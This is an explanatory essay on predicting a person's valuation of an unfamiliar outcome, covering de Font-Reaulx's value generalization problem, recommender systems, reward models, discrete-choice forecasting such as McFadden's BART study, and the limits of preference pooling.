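# Predicting how a person would judge an outcome they have never met

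## What does it mean to predict a person's view of an outcome they have never met?

People often predict what someone else would think of something that has not happened yet. A host guesses whether a guest will eat octopus, and a daughter guesses whether her father could stand a flat without a garden. Some of these guesses concern things the other person has never come across or even thought about. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) gives an extreme case in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. He does not know Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is highly confident that the cousin would rather not have a scorpion in his bedroom tonight. Few people would disagree, although de Font-Reaulx has never seen the cousin do or say anything about scorpions, and the cousin may never have thought about the matter.

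De Font-Reaulx first presented the paper as a poster at a 2023 workshop on AI and moral philosophy, and uses the case to argue about what machines could learn about human values. The puzzle also arises when people make the prediction. It helps to say what there is to know about a stranger's view of an outcome they have never met before asking how anyone could know it.

### Outcomes, valuations and the value function

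An outcome is a way things could turn out, described in as much detail as the case needs. De Font-Reaulx formally defines it as a set of possible worlds, or complete ways the world could be. The outcome "the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" is the set of all possible worlds in which the tower stands in Rome, however else those worlds differ. The level of detail matters because a loose description includes things that people judge very differently. "A scorpion in the bedroom" covers both a live one under the pillow and a dead one inside a glass paperweight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) makes the same point with Nora, who wants tea. Owning a cup of tea that she never drinks would probably not satisfy her, and if the tea were stale or full of arsenic, she might well protest that this was not what she wanted.

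A valuation is how good or bad a person would judge an outcome to be if they met it. De Font-Reaulx writes it as a pair ⟨*o*, *v*⟩, an outcome and a number. A person's value function *V* collects these pairs for every outcome they care about, including those they have never thought of, so *V*(*o*) is their valuation of outcome *o*. Valuations describe the person's psychology, not what would be good for them. Someone who smokes because he wrongly believes it hardly affects his health may give smoking a high valuation, and a correct prediction of his *V* must reproduce that high number.

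The clause "if they met it" makes a valuation a disposition, like fragility. A glass is fragile even while it sits untouched on the shelf. Philosophers describe some beliefs in a similar way. Most people have never considered whether Ronald McDonald was president of the United States, yet they would agree at once that he was not. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls this a tacit belief and distinguishes it from a standing belief, which a person has stored but is not thinking about at the moment. Desires can be standing too. In the Stanford entry on desire, Ben wants new skates for months but isn't thinking about them for most of that time. The cousin's aversion to the scorpion need not be a standing one, since he may have nothing stored about scorpions. It resembles a tacit belief. On one account, a person tacitly believes what follows easily from things they already believe.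 If valuations work the same way, the cousin's aversion follows from things he already wants and believes, and an outsider who knew those things could work it out too.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes two standard objections to defining beliefs by behaviour. First, someone who expects rain will take an umbrella only if she also thinks umbrellas keep water off and minds getting wet. Second, people conceal their beliefs, as a Muscovite who condemned Stalin's purges in 1937 had good reason to do. Both objections also apply to defining a person's view of an outcome by behaviour. A guest who detests a present may thank the giver warmly, so the visible reaction is only evidence of the guest's view. Some philosophers go further and hold that only desires currently active in the mind are real, and that a "standing desire" is just a tendency to produce one. This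 dispute matters less for prediction, because a prediction can be right or wrong about a stable tendency. But people may not always have a stable tendency to predict, and *Beyond expert users* (2026) models shoppers whose preferences form only during the conversation about what to buy.

A valuation is also different from the person's own forecast of it. In *You Know What You Will Like*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied members of the film-rating site MovieLens, who said how they expected to rate films they had not seen. In 551 cases, the member entered a rating at least a day later. Forecasts and ratings correlated at 0.69, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and the forecasts missed by an average of 0.61 stars on a scale from half a star to five stars. Some of that gap comes from the circumstances of the viewing, such as the member's mood or company, which no forecast could capture and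 which hardly belong in *V*. Members made 26,020 forecasts, most of which have no later rating to check against, so the sample also leans towards films people chose to watch. Still, people can evidently forecast their own valuations, though imperfectly.

### The value generalization problem

A person's choices and words reveal only part of *V*, their valuations of some outcomes. De Font-Reaulx labels this part *S*. Anyone who wants to predict the person builds a model of them, *V′*, and can check it against *S*. But a *V′* that matches *V* perfectly on *S* may still assign any value to an outcome outside *S*. De Font-Reaulx calls the task of inferring the rest of *V* from *S* the value generalization problem.

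His example is a man called Ben who has made his views known on tuna, van Gogh and the latest tax rise. With some invented numbers, three models of Ben might look like this:

| Outcome | Has Ben shown his view? | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuna for lunch | Yes | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| A van Gogh on the wall | Yes | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| The latest tax rise | Yes | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| A scorpion in the bedroom tonight | No | −90 | 0 | +10 |

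All three models fit Ben's record equally well, so a reader who finds model C absurd is drawing on something other than the first three rows. The value generalization problem is to work out what that is and whether we can rely on it.

A different and more familiar difficulty is what De Font-Reaulx calls the underdetermination problem. The same behaviour is compatible with many different values, so an observer can go wrong even about outcomes on which Ben *has* acted. If Ben takes a can of anchovies off the shelf, he may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. Already knowing that Ben hates anchovies would help, because a mistake would then be the more likely explanation. But an observer who interpreted every one of Ben's actions correctly would have got only *S* right, and still wouldn't know how Ben would judge the scorpion.

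Asking the person is often the right approach, which is why *S* includes speech as well as behaviour. But its use is limited, partly because there are too many outcomes and people tire of questions. MovieLens showed its question about unseen films on its homepage about three million times, and Chen and colleagues report that 98.8% of those prompts went unanswered. People also find it hard to say in advance what will matter to them. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026), participants who compared screen designs cited different considerations depending on the design in front of them, such as the legibility of the font when the app was for reading. A general statement of taste written beforehand would have missed some of this. The observer also can't ask about an outcome that nobody has thought of.

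The problem would also be easier if people valued everything by one simple rule, such as how much pleasure it brings. A few observations would then be enough to identify the rule and predict a person's other judgments from it. De Font-Reaulx doubts that any such rule exists, and lists things people value that seem to have nothing in common, including burgers, fast cars, freedom of speech, the survival of the tiger and a goal for Liverpool. He then argues that these values are less disordered than they look, which is the part of his position that most needs testing.

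### Three ways for an outcome to be new

"An outcome they have never met" covers three situations, and a method that copes with one may fail in another.

An outcome can be new to one person but familiar to many others, such as a film she has not seen or a kind of wine she has never bought. *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* (2026) sorts wines into categories by region, grape and price tier, then predicts which untried category a customer will buy next from the features of the wines and the purchases of similar customers. Other people's records provide information about the outcome, but it is uncertain how closely this customer resembles those people.

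The outcome may also be new to everyone. When shops first sold microwave ovens, someone wondering whether his mother would like one could not draw on the experience of earlier owners. De Font-Reaulx mentions new technology and novel catastrophes as examples. This kind of novelty comes in degrees. A film released this week has no ratings, but it can be compared with earlier films by its director, cast and genre, whereas the first microwave could be compared with little more than the ordinary oven. Chen and colleagues point out that a new release is harder to judge for both the recommender, which has few ratings to go on, and the viewer, who has only trailers and reviews.

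The remaining situation is easy to overlook because it looks ordinary. Suppose a man must decide whether to sell his late mother's piano to pay for a new roof, and he can't reach his sister to ask her. She learned to play on it, has not touched it for twenty years, quarrelled with her mother about practising, and has a daughter who starts lessons in the autumn. Many families have sold pianos and mended roofs, but he can learn little from them about what his sister would think of this sale. De Font-Reaulx says that most human values are contextual in this way. He grants that there are real correlations, such as the one between high income and a liking for opera, but says they give little guidance once the case depends on circumstances that belong to one person.

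Finding a scorpion in the bedroom may be new to the cousin, but it has happened to plenty of other people, and a survey of them would yield the right prediction without any reasoning about him in particular. So the example shows that one can be confident about a stranger's valuation without any record of his behaviour, but it doesn't show how. De Font-Reaulx credits his own confidence to reasoning about what the cousin wants, but knowing that people dislike scorpions would have served as well. Changing the story separates the two explanations. If the cousin bred scorpions and one had been missing from its tank since this morning, most people would guess that he would be relieved to find it in the bedroom, even though the survey would suggest the opposite.

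### Two ways of predicting, and a notation

A preference model is a statistical model that researchers fit to recorded choices or ratings and use to predict further ones. An aggregate preference model pools the records of many people. De Font-Reaulx's example is the music service Spotify, which uses what a listener has played before and patterns across all its listeners to predict whether she will enjoy a band she has never heard. The model relies on regularities, such as the fact that people who rated certain items highly also tended to rate another item highly, and doesn't require an explanation of why she likes anything.

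Theory of mind here means explaining and predicting a person by the beliefs, desires and aims we attribute to them. In an everyday example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Sydney walks to the fridge, and we explain this by saying that she wanted a beer and thought there was one inside. We can use the same reasoning to predict what someone will do or how they would judge an outcome. The cousin presumably wants to stay healthy and believes that scorpions sting, so he would judge a scorpion in the room to be bad. How bad depends on how likely he thinks a sting is and how much he would mind it. The predictor needs to be right about what the cousin wants and believes, but does not need a record of anyone's dealings with scorpions.

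A utility function represents preferences by giving a higher number to a preferred outcome. If Nora prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent her preferences, and so do 50, 7 and 1, as long as only the order counts. A cardinal utility function also represents how much more she prefers one thing to another. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that one can derive these strengths from a large enough set of pairwise preferences, if the person is minimally rational. De Font-Reaulx equates his *V* with a cardinal utility function. The notation is widespread. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), approaches that describe human values as preferences, often called "reward" or "utility", dominate both the theory and practice of making AI systems act as people want. A utility function only records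 valuations, and the numbers must be found some other way, so it is not a third method of prediction.

### Who needs such predictions

A friend choosing a birthday present has to predict whether the recipient will like it, and usually cannot ask without spoiling the surprise. The outcome is typically new only to the recipient, and a wrong guess means returning the present to the shop. Knowing someone well does not guarantee an accurate prediction. Chen and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Yeomans and colleagues in which a recommender system predicted which jokes a person would find funny better than the person's friends and family did.

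The stakes are much higher for a surrogate, a person who decides for a patient who cannot. The patient may never have lived with the condition a treatment would leave her in, and may never have talked about it. Other patients' choices are an uncertain guide because the decision also depends on particulars, such as who is at home, what she feared and what she still hoped to do. Nobody can ask her, and often there is no way to find out afterwards whether the surrogate's answer was right.

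An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, routinely has to make such predictions because people give it incomplete instructions. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) observes that vague requests leave these systems more discretion over how to do the job. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test for agents that operate a phone, opens with the example of a user who wants to book a restaurant. The agent can infer the usual restaurant from past reservations and orders but must ask for the time and the number of guests. To decide correctly what to infer and what to ask, the agent has to predict which of the user's preferences the record already settles.

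How much to leave to such an agent depends on how serious a wrong guess would be. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (2026) contrasts buying a six-dollar pack of batteries with choosing medical treatment or buying a house, and proposes that delegation works best where preferences are explicit, results are easy to check and stakes are low. Users seem to want something similar. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) presented a group of adults with 45 scenarios from nine areas of life, and their open-ended answers favoured letting the AI do much of the work while they kept oversight, approval or the final decision. De Font-Reaulx adds that the more a system can do, the more it needs to predict. A program that picks the next song needs the part of *V* that concerns songs, while one that could alter far more of the world would need far more of *V*, including the part that covers events without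 precedent.

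## How do preference models make a prediction, and where do they work?

Recommender systems like Spotify's date back to the early 1990s, and related models now score chatbots' answers and forecast demand for railway lines. Some of these models rely mainly on patterns across people and others on patterns across things, and this determines which new outcomes a model can handle.

### Collaborative filtering

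Collaborative filtering predicts how someone will rate an item from ratings that they and other people have already given, without needing a description of the item. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, explain the version that dominated the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. The system gives every user and every item a list of the same length, perhaps 20 to 100 numbers. Each number in an item's list measures how much of some trait the item has, and the matching number in a user's list measures how much that user likes the trait. Nobody chooses the traits in advance. Some turn out to be recognisable, such as comedy versus drama, and others have no obvious meaning.

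Suppose that each list has just two numbers and that Mira has not heard a certain song. Her ratings of other songs give her the list (0.8, −0.6), so she tends to like the first trait and dislike the second. The song's numbers have to come from people who have heard it. Tom, whose list is (1, 0), rated it one star higher than its average and his own rating habits would suggest. Ines, whose list is (0, 1), rated it half a star lower than expected. The list (1.0, −0.5) reproduces both ratings, so the system assigns it to the song. To predict Mira's rating, the system multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results:

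0.8 × 1.0 + (−0.6) × (−0.5) = 1.1

Mira's dislike of the second trait raises the prediction because the song has less of that trait than usual. The system then adds the averages. If songs average 3.4 stars, this song averages 0.2 more, and Mira usually gives 0.3 less, the prediction is 3.4 + 0.2 − 0.3 + 1.1 = 4.4 stars.

In practice, the system starts without either set of lists. One common procedure holds the items' numbers fixed while it solves for the users' numbers, then does the reverse, and repeats both steps until the errors stop shrinking. A penalty on large numbers makes the system less likely to fit chance patterns in the data.

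Only the 1.1 in this example reflects a match between Mira and the song. The other terms would be the same for any equally critical listener, and Koren and colleagues note that such terms tend to account for much of the variation in real ratings. A recommender can therefore look accurate while capturing little of anyone's particular taste.

The Netflix data contained more than 100 million ratings by about 500,000 customers of more than 17,000 films, or roughly 200 ratings per customer and nearly 6,000 per film. Netflix's own system had a root-mean-square error of 0.95 stars, a measure of the typical miss that gives extra weight to large ones. By 2008 the best entry had reduced the error by 9.46%, to about 0.86 stars on a five-star scale. This improvement depended on having many earlier ratings both of the film and by the viewer. Without ratings, the system cannot recommend a new song or make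 recommendations to a new listener, which engineers call the cold start problem. Descriptions of the items can help. At the radio service Pandora, for instance, trained analysts scored each song on hundreds of musical characteristics.

### The Bradley-Terry reward model

Companies that build chatbots often ask people to compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. They then fit a preference model called a reward model to these comparisons, and train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The usual form is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a single score *r*:

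P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5. A lead of one point gives about 0.73, and three points gives about 0.95. Developers fit the model by looking for the scores that make the recorded comparisons as probable as possible. If 73 of 100 raters preferred A to B, and no other data affected the scores, the best fit would put A about one point above B. The model would then predict A for all 100 raters, including the 27 who chose B.

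Unlike a collaborative filter, a reward model can score an answer that nobody has rated, because *r* is a neural network that computes the score from the text. The score predicts a person's judgment well when the new answer resembles the rated ones in ways that matter to people, and when that person judges much as the raters did.

Giving each option a single score also imposes a strict order. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that someone may prefer an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple. No three numbers can reproduce that pattern, since the apple's score would have to be higher than itself. On a test built from such cycles, Bradley-Terry models did no better than guessing, while an alternative that represents each answer by several numbers was almost always right.

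### What personalised reward models add

A personalised reward model is meant to capture the differences between users that a single score loses. *LoRe* (2025) does this with a small set of reward functions that all users share and a set of weights for each user. If one function rewarded brevity and another rewarded warmth, an impatient user might have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and a lonely one 0.1 and 0.9. This is collaborative filtering, except that the item's numbers come from its text rather than from other people's ratings. The model can therefore score an answer that nobody has rated, and it needs only a few comparisons from a new user to set their weights.

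Another approach is to describe the user in words. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) uses a language model to write this description from the user's past choices, then gives it to the model that judges the answers. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) writes a new description and a weighted list of criteria for each question. It reports an average improvement of 2.31% over earlier methods, and about 3% more from generating several sets of criteria and drawing on the preferences of similar users.

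*One Adapts to Any* (2026) compared these methods with a single Bradley-Terry model fitted to everybody, which shows how much personalisation helps. The comparison used two sets of choices by real people. In PRISM, participants chose between chatbot replies in conversation, and in Reddit TLDR they chose between two summaries of a forum post. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Method | PRISM | Reddit TLDR (up to 100 training comparisons per user) |
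|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, not fitted to these data | 60.3% | 64.4% |
| One Bradley-Terry model for everybody | 64.4% | 67.8% |
| SynthesizeMe, fine-tuned | 64.4% | 68.1% |
| Best personalised model | 65.3% | 69.6% |

The best model, which the paper itself introduces, starts with the same weights for every user and adjusts them slightly for each one. It leads by 0.9 points on PRISM and 1.8 on Reddit TLDR, but part of that lead probably comes from using a better underlying reward model. Most of the rival methods used an older version, with which the new method scored 64.9% on PRISM and 68.8% on Reddit TLDR. PRISM also has little data per user, with about six conversations each in this comparison.

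More data per person did not help in a later test. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) split each user's weights into a part shared by everyone and a personal part. They studied 200 users, with a median of 225 comparisons each, from Community Alignment, a large collection of comparisons from five countries. Switching off the personal part changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, well within the noise. Even users with more than 250 comparisons showed no benefit from it. For newcomers, a personal adjustment based on five comparisons reduced accuracy by 1.2 points, and one based on fifty was no better than treating the newcomer like everyone else.

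Eldagla and colleagues also tested their method on artificial users with strong and often opposed tastes, to check whether it was too weak to find individual differences. A single shared direction predicted 52% of these users' choices, while each user's own direction predicted 91%. The method can evidently detect individual differences when they are large and take a form it can represent. Real people's differences may be subtler, or may depend on features of the text that the underlying model doesn't separate. But on present evidence, shared preferences account for nearly all of these models' success in predicting real choices.

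The same group found an error that had inflated earlier results. The code released with *LoRe* stored each chosen answer as ordinary text and each rejected answer as a programming list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the chosen answer from the punctuation alone. After the group corrected the format, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the existing reward model.

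Some other impressive figures come from tests that don't use real people's choices. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) evaluates its method on three widely used benchmarks. Two construct preferences from different dimensions of answer quality, and the third simulates users by mixing existing reward models. A high score on these benchmarks shows that a method can recover a programmed rule.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to real people, using 2,830 questions from users whose personal criteria for a good answer are on record. For each question, a language model wrote one answer to satisfy the criteria and another to avoid them. Without any information about the user, the best judge picked the intended answer at most 75.94% of the time in any subject area. Given the user's criteria, it was right 97.8% to 99.1% of the time, which is less surprising because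 the judge was the same language model that had written the answers. The more useful finding is that the criteria are hard to infer. General reward models predicted worse when a user's past questions were added to their input, but a separate model trained to turn that history into criteria brought accuracy back to the original level and often above it.

### Pricing an option that does not exist yet

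A model that works with attributes can predict how many people will use a railway before it opens, which collaborative filtering cannot do. In 1966 the economist Kelvin Lancaster proposed that people want goods for their attributes. On this view, a commuter judges a bus by how long it takes, what it costs and how far she has to walk to the stop. If her past choices show how much each of these matters to her, they also indicate how she would judge a new combination of them.

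The economist Daniel McFadden turned this kind of reasoning into a practical forecasting tool, the multinomial logit model. It gives each option a score *s* by multiplying each attribute by its own weight and adding the results. The probability of choosing an option is e^*s* for that option divided by the sum of e^*s* over all options. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula again.

Suppose that recorded trips show that each minute of travel lowers the score by 0.05 and each dollar lowers it by 0.4. A town has cars and buses, and the council is considering a train:

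| Option | Minutes | Cost | Score | Share before the train | Predicted share with the train |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 25 | $4 | −2.85 | 61% | 39% |
| Bus | 50 | $2 | −3.30 | 39% | 25% |
| Train | 35 | $3 | −2.95 | – | 36% |

The model can estimate how much travellers would value this train, even though nobody has taken it, because their choices between car and bus have already shown how much they value time and money. A known weakness of the model's simple form is that it predicts the train will draw the same proportion of travellers from the car as from the bus, when a real train might attract mostly people who already use public transport.

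McFadden looked for a severe test of the method and found one in the Bay Area Rapid Transit system, or BART, an electric railway then under construction around San Francisco. Planners at the time mostly used gravity models, which predict the flow of trips between two districts from their size and the travel time between them. These models had no good way to represent an entirely new kind of transport. McFadden's team surveyed individual travellers in 1972 and 1973, fitted a model to their choices and interviewed the same people again in 1975, when BART was running. McFadden (2002), in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, reports how the forecasts for journeys to work turned out:

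| Way of travelling to work | Actual share in 1975 | McFadden's forecast | Official forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.2% | 6.3% | about 15% |
| Bus | 12.2% | 14.9% | – |
| Carpool | 21.7% | 22.9% | – |
| Driving alone | 59.9% | 55.8% | – |

The official forecast was more than twice the actual figure, while McFadden's was off by a tenth of a percentage point. He attributes the official number to a loose use of gravity models "with a dollop of BART boosterism". He also says his team was to some extent right for the wrong reasons, because they overestimated how far people would walk to public transport. Their forecasts for the bus and for driving alone were off by 2.7 and 4.1 points. We can't tell from a single forecast how often such errors will cancel out.

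The forecast was possible because BART was a new combination of familiar attributes. Commuters already had experience of fares, waiting times and walks to a stop, so researchers could use a survey to estimate a weight for each. They can't do this for an attribute that people have never had to trade off against anything else. Market researchers partly solve this problem with conjoint analysis. They invent products that differ in several attributes, ask people to choose between them, and calculate from the choices what each attribute is worth. McFadden concluded that well-designed questions about hypothetical choices greatly improve forecasts for innovative products. But researchers still have to think of the attribute and describe it so that people can judge it.

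BART's planners needed to know how many people would take the train, not which ones. If a model gives one commuter an 80% chance of taking it and another a 20% chance, and only the second does, the model predicts the total correctly despite being wrong about both people. Conversely, predicting that no commuter would use BART would have been right for nearly 94% of journeys to work, without any information about the travellers. McFadden's model gave each traveller a probability based on the details of their own trip, but we can't tell from the shares he reports how well it distinguished train users from other travellers.

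## Why do these models fail on a specific outcome without precedent?

McFadden forecast the use of a railway that nobody had yet ridden, so novelty alone does not make a preference model fail. It is harder to predict how one person would judge an outcome that is both new and specific to her circumstances. There are three arguments that preference models will fail at this, based on the pooling of many people's answers, the number of circumstances that can matter, and the lack of records about anything new. The first comes from research on chatbots, and de Font-Reaulx makes the other two.

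### Pooling

A reward model usually learns from data that show which answer a rater chose but not who the rater was. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. They proved that a Bradley-Terry model fitted without it ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the share of people who prefer it to another option, averaged over all the other options.

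Suppose 60% of people rank three options A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C with 60% of people, so its average win rate is 0.6. B beats A with 40% and C with everyone, for an average of 0.7. C beats A with 40% and B with nobody, for an average of 0.2. The fitted model therefore ranks B above A, although 60% of people prefer A to B.

This follows from the way the fitting works. If the scores implied a lower average win rate for B than the records show, raising B's score would make the records more probable. The fit is at its best only when the implied and recorded averages agree for every option. But the model has a single score for each option, so it can match the averages and still get each separate comparison wrong:

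| Comparison | People who prefer the first option | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 42% |
| A or C | 60% | 78% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

Everyone in this example ranks C directly below B, like a slightly worse copy of it. Without C, the model would correctly put A ahead. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists among the known faults of Borda count that adding similar options can change the winner. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) has a similar case in which five people rank three colours. Red gets the highest Borda count, although three of the five prefer blue to red, because all five rank green just below red.

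The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs of options drawn at random, and a model that can give any option any score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that a model that only adds up weighted features cannot reproduce Borda count. There are also ways to avoid the reversal. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Xiao and colleagues showed in 2025 that the fitted ranking respects majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison, and Hollender and Kraiczy showed in 2026 that reweighting the fitting procedure can do the same. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) describes another reweighting that handles near-copies. Even with these fixes, a model that ranks A first is still wrong about the 40% who prefer B.

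Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American school pupils on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for students from low-income families. Say that 80% of users lose one point of value from reading about it and 20% gain twenty points. Users gain 3.2 points on average, but four in five comparisons favor the answer that leaves the grant out, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. They prove that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone, however many there are.

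Pooling does much less harm when people differ only by random noise that affects every option alike. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the model then ranks options by their average value. Pooling causes more serious errors when disagreement is concentrated on particular options, and they found such a case in real data. Raters had judged half of a set of chatbot answers by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness, but the data given to the model did not include which standard applied. The researchers then tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into answering harmfully. A model trained only on the harmlessness judgments scored the harmful answer higher in 3.7% of cases, compared with 25.1% for a model trained on both halves.

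Their remedy gives each answer a range of scores instead of one, with a wide range meaning that people disagree about the answer. In one version, judging answers by the low end of the range cut the jailbreak figure from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy about helpfulness. But a developer can't tell from the range which side a particular person is on. Developers may not notice the disagreement at all, because alignment datasets filter out examples on which raters disagree, as *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out.

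The objection that models pool different people's judgments is valid only for models that ignore who is answering, and it applies to familiar outcomes as much as to new ones. Whether a model that accounts for whose judgment it is predicting does better in practice depends on measurements of individuals. Personalised reward models have shown only small gains, so the improvement may be limited.

### Specificity

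A simple count supports de Font-Reaulx's point that precedents are a poor guide to personal situations. Suppose we describe people by 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether they learned to play on the family piano, quarrelled with their mother about practising, or have a child about to start lessons. These facts can combine in 2^20 = 1,048,576 ways, so a million records average about one person per combination. With 33 facts, there are more combinations than people alive. A man who wonders what his sister would think of selling the piano can't look up how people exactly like her reacted.

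The count overstates the problem for some people and understates it for others, because facts about people tend to go together. A person with an ordinary combination may have thousands of counterparts, while an unusual person has none. We could find more people by matching on fewer facts, but they would resemble her less. Deciding which group to compare a case with is called the reference class problem. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias et al., 2025) describes a related dilemma for AI systems trained on human behaviour. The human sample misrepresents a class broad enough to cover every environment in which a system may operate, but a system trained on a narrow class can hardly generalise beyond it.

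A regression doesn't need a record of every combination because, like McFadden's model, it can give each fact a weight and add up the weights of the facts that are true of a person. With 20 facts, it has to estimate only 21 numbers, one weight per fact and a starting value, and a million records are ample for that.

This economy comes from assuming additivity: each fact counts for the same amount whatever else is true. The scorpion breeder shows what can go wrong. In the table below, the numbers are invented, and the bottom right cell is the one that a regression would have to predict:

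| | No scorpion in the bedroom | A scorpion in the bedroom |
|---|---|---|
| None missing from its tank | 0 | −90 |
| One missing from its tank | −20 | Additive prediction: −110. More likely: about −5 |

When a breeder is missing a scorpion and finds one in his bedroom, the regression counts each fact as bad, adds them up, and predicts that he will judge the outcome as worse than either fact alone. That prediction is too negative, because the two facts together mean he has found his missing animal.

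The regression could include an extra weight for that pair of facts. Twenty facts form only 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, so a million records could in principle be enough to estimate a weight for each, but each weight can be estimated only from people to whom that combination applies. If one person in 10,000 keeps scorpions and one keeper in 100 has lost one today, a million records contain about one person to whom both facts apply. Specificity is therefore a serious problem when a judgment depends on a rare combination of facts, and a minor one when it depends on a few common facts. De Font-Reaulx does not measure how often judgments depend on rare combinations.

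More records also don't help if they leave out the fact that matters. Rodemann and colleagues explain that when researchers lack access to decisive personal characteristics, recorded ones such as age and sex can look more influential than they are. This error doesn't shrink as the sample grows. If nobody recorded the quarrels about practising, a model couldn't learn what they mean to the sister from the records of another million families.

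Scoring options by adding weighted features can even lead a model to rank two options in the opposite order from everyone whose judgments it was fitted to. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2024 theorem by Ge and colleagues that proves this can happen. In the case they constructed, everyone prefers one option to another, but a Bradley-Terry model fitted to their pooled comparisons reverses the order, even though another model in the same family would have matched their preference. The theorem doesn't show that such reversals are common.

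### No precedent

De Font-Reaulx thinks a statistical approach is bound to be inadequate for outcomes that have never occurred, because it has no earlier instances to generalise from. In collaborative filtering, this is called the cold start problem. If a song has no ratings, the penalty on large numbers sets every number in its list to zero, so the model can't match the song to Mira's tastes. If songs average 3.4 stars and Mira usually gives 0.3 less, the model predicts that she will give any unrated song 3.1, whether it is a lullaby or death metal.

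Models that work with attributes avoid this problem unless the attribute itself is new. Suppose the train in the earlier example had no driver, in a town where every car and bus has one. The recorded trips contain no driverless option, so any weight for "driverless" fits them equally well. With a weight of zero, the model predicts that 36% of travellers will take the train. With a weight of −1 the share falls to 17%, and with +1 it rises to 60%. Most fitting procedures penalise large weights, so they would choose zero, and the forecast would be the same as for a train with a driver, with no warning that the weight had no data behind it.

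A new outcome can often be described by features that people already have views about. A driverless train, for example, may differ from an ordinary one in its risk of accidents, its punctuality and whether anyone is on board to help. Commuters already have views about all of these, and a survey can measure how much each matters to them. The same approach works for many unprecedented catastrophes. Nobody has lived through a large asteroid impact in a modern city, but a model that gives weight to deaths, injuries and lost homes will predict that people would hate it.

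Someone still has to decide which old attributes describe the new outcome, and the answer varies from person to person. A blind passenger may care mainly that there is nobody to ask for help on a driverless train, while a retired train driver may think of his former colleagues' jobs. Two people who care equally about safety may disagree about whether losing the driver makes the train safer, because only one of them believes that computers brake faster than people. Two commuters who rank the car and the bus alike for different reasons can also disagree about the train. Translating a new outcome into old attributes for a particular person therefore requires a theory of what she wants and what she believes the outcome would bring, even if the rest of the calculation is statistical.

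Despite this rejoinder, preference models can still be useful for new outcomes. McFadden's team had a theory of commuters in general, which worked well because most people experience a fare or a walk in much the same way. A theory of the individual becomes more necessary as people differ more in how they interpret the new outcome.

### Tests on unfamiliar outputs

Reward models for chatbots offer the most direct recent evidence, because they constantly have to score unfamiliar answers. When developers train a chatbot to get high scores from a reward model, its answers can change in length, format and style until they no longer resemble the ones people rated. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the reward-model generalization gap as the difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences on its training data and how well it predicts them on answers from the chatbot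 trained with it.

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on collections of comparisons they had not been trained on. The table shows how often models built on Llama 3.1, an openly available language model, picked the preferred answer in three collections about helpfulness. Guessing would score 50%.

| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
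|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

Models usually scored higher on a collection if they had been trained on it. The model trained on HelpSteer3 fell from 79.3% on that collection to 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful. Part of that fall reflects a harder test, since even the model trained on Anthropic Helpful scored only 72.6% there. The remaining 11.7 points were lost because the model had trained on a different collection. Across all the collections and both families of models in the study, that loss averaged 5.22 points. In a few cases there was no loss. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection about safety, a model trained on a different safety collection scored 96.5%, compared with 89.3% for the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself.

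Preferred answers in HelpSteer3 are about seven times as long as those in Anthropic Helpful, but the two collections also used different labelling procedures, and UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4 instead of people. Le and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these causes, so some of the loss may come from a change of judge. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites an experiment in which one type of reward model lost up to 7% of its accuracy on answers written by a different language model.

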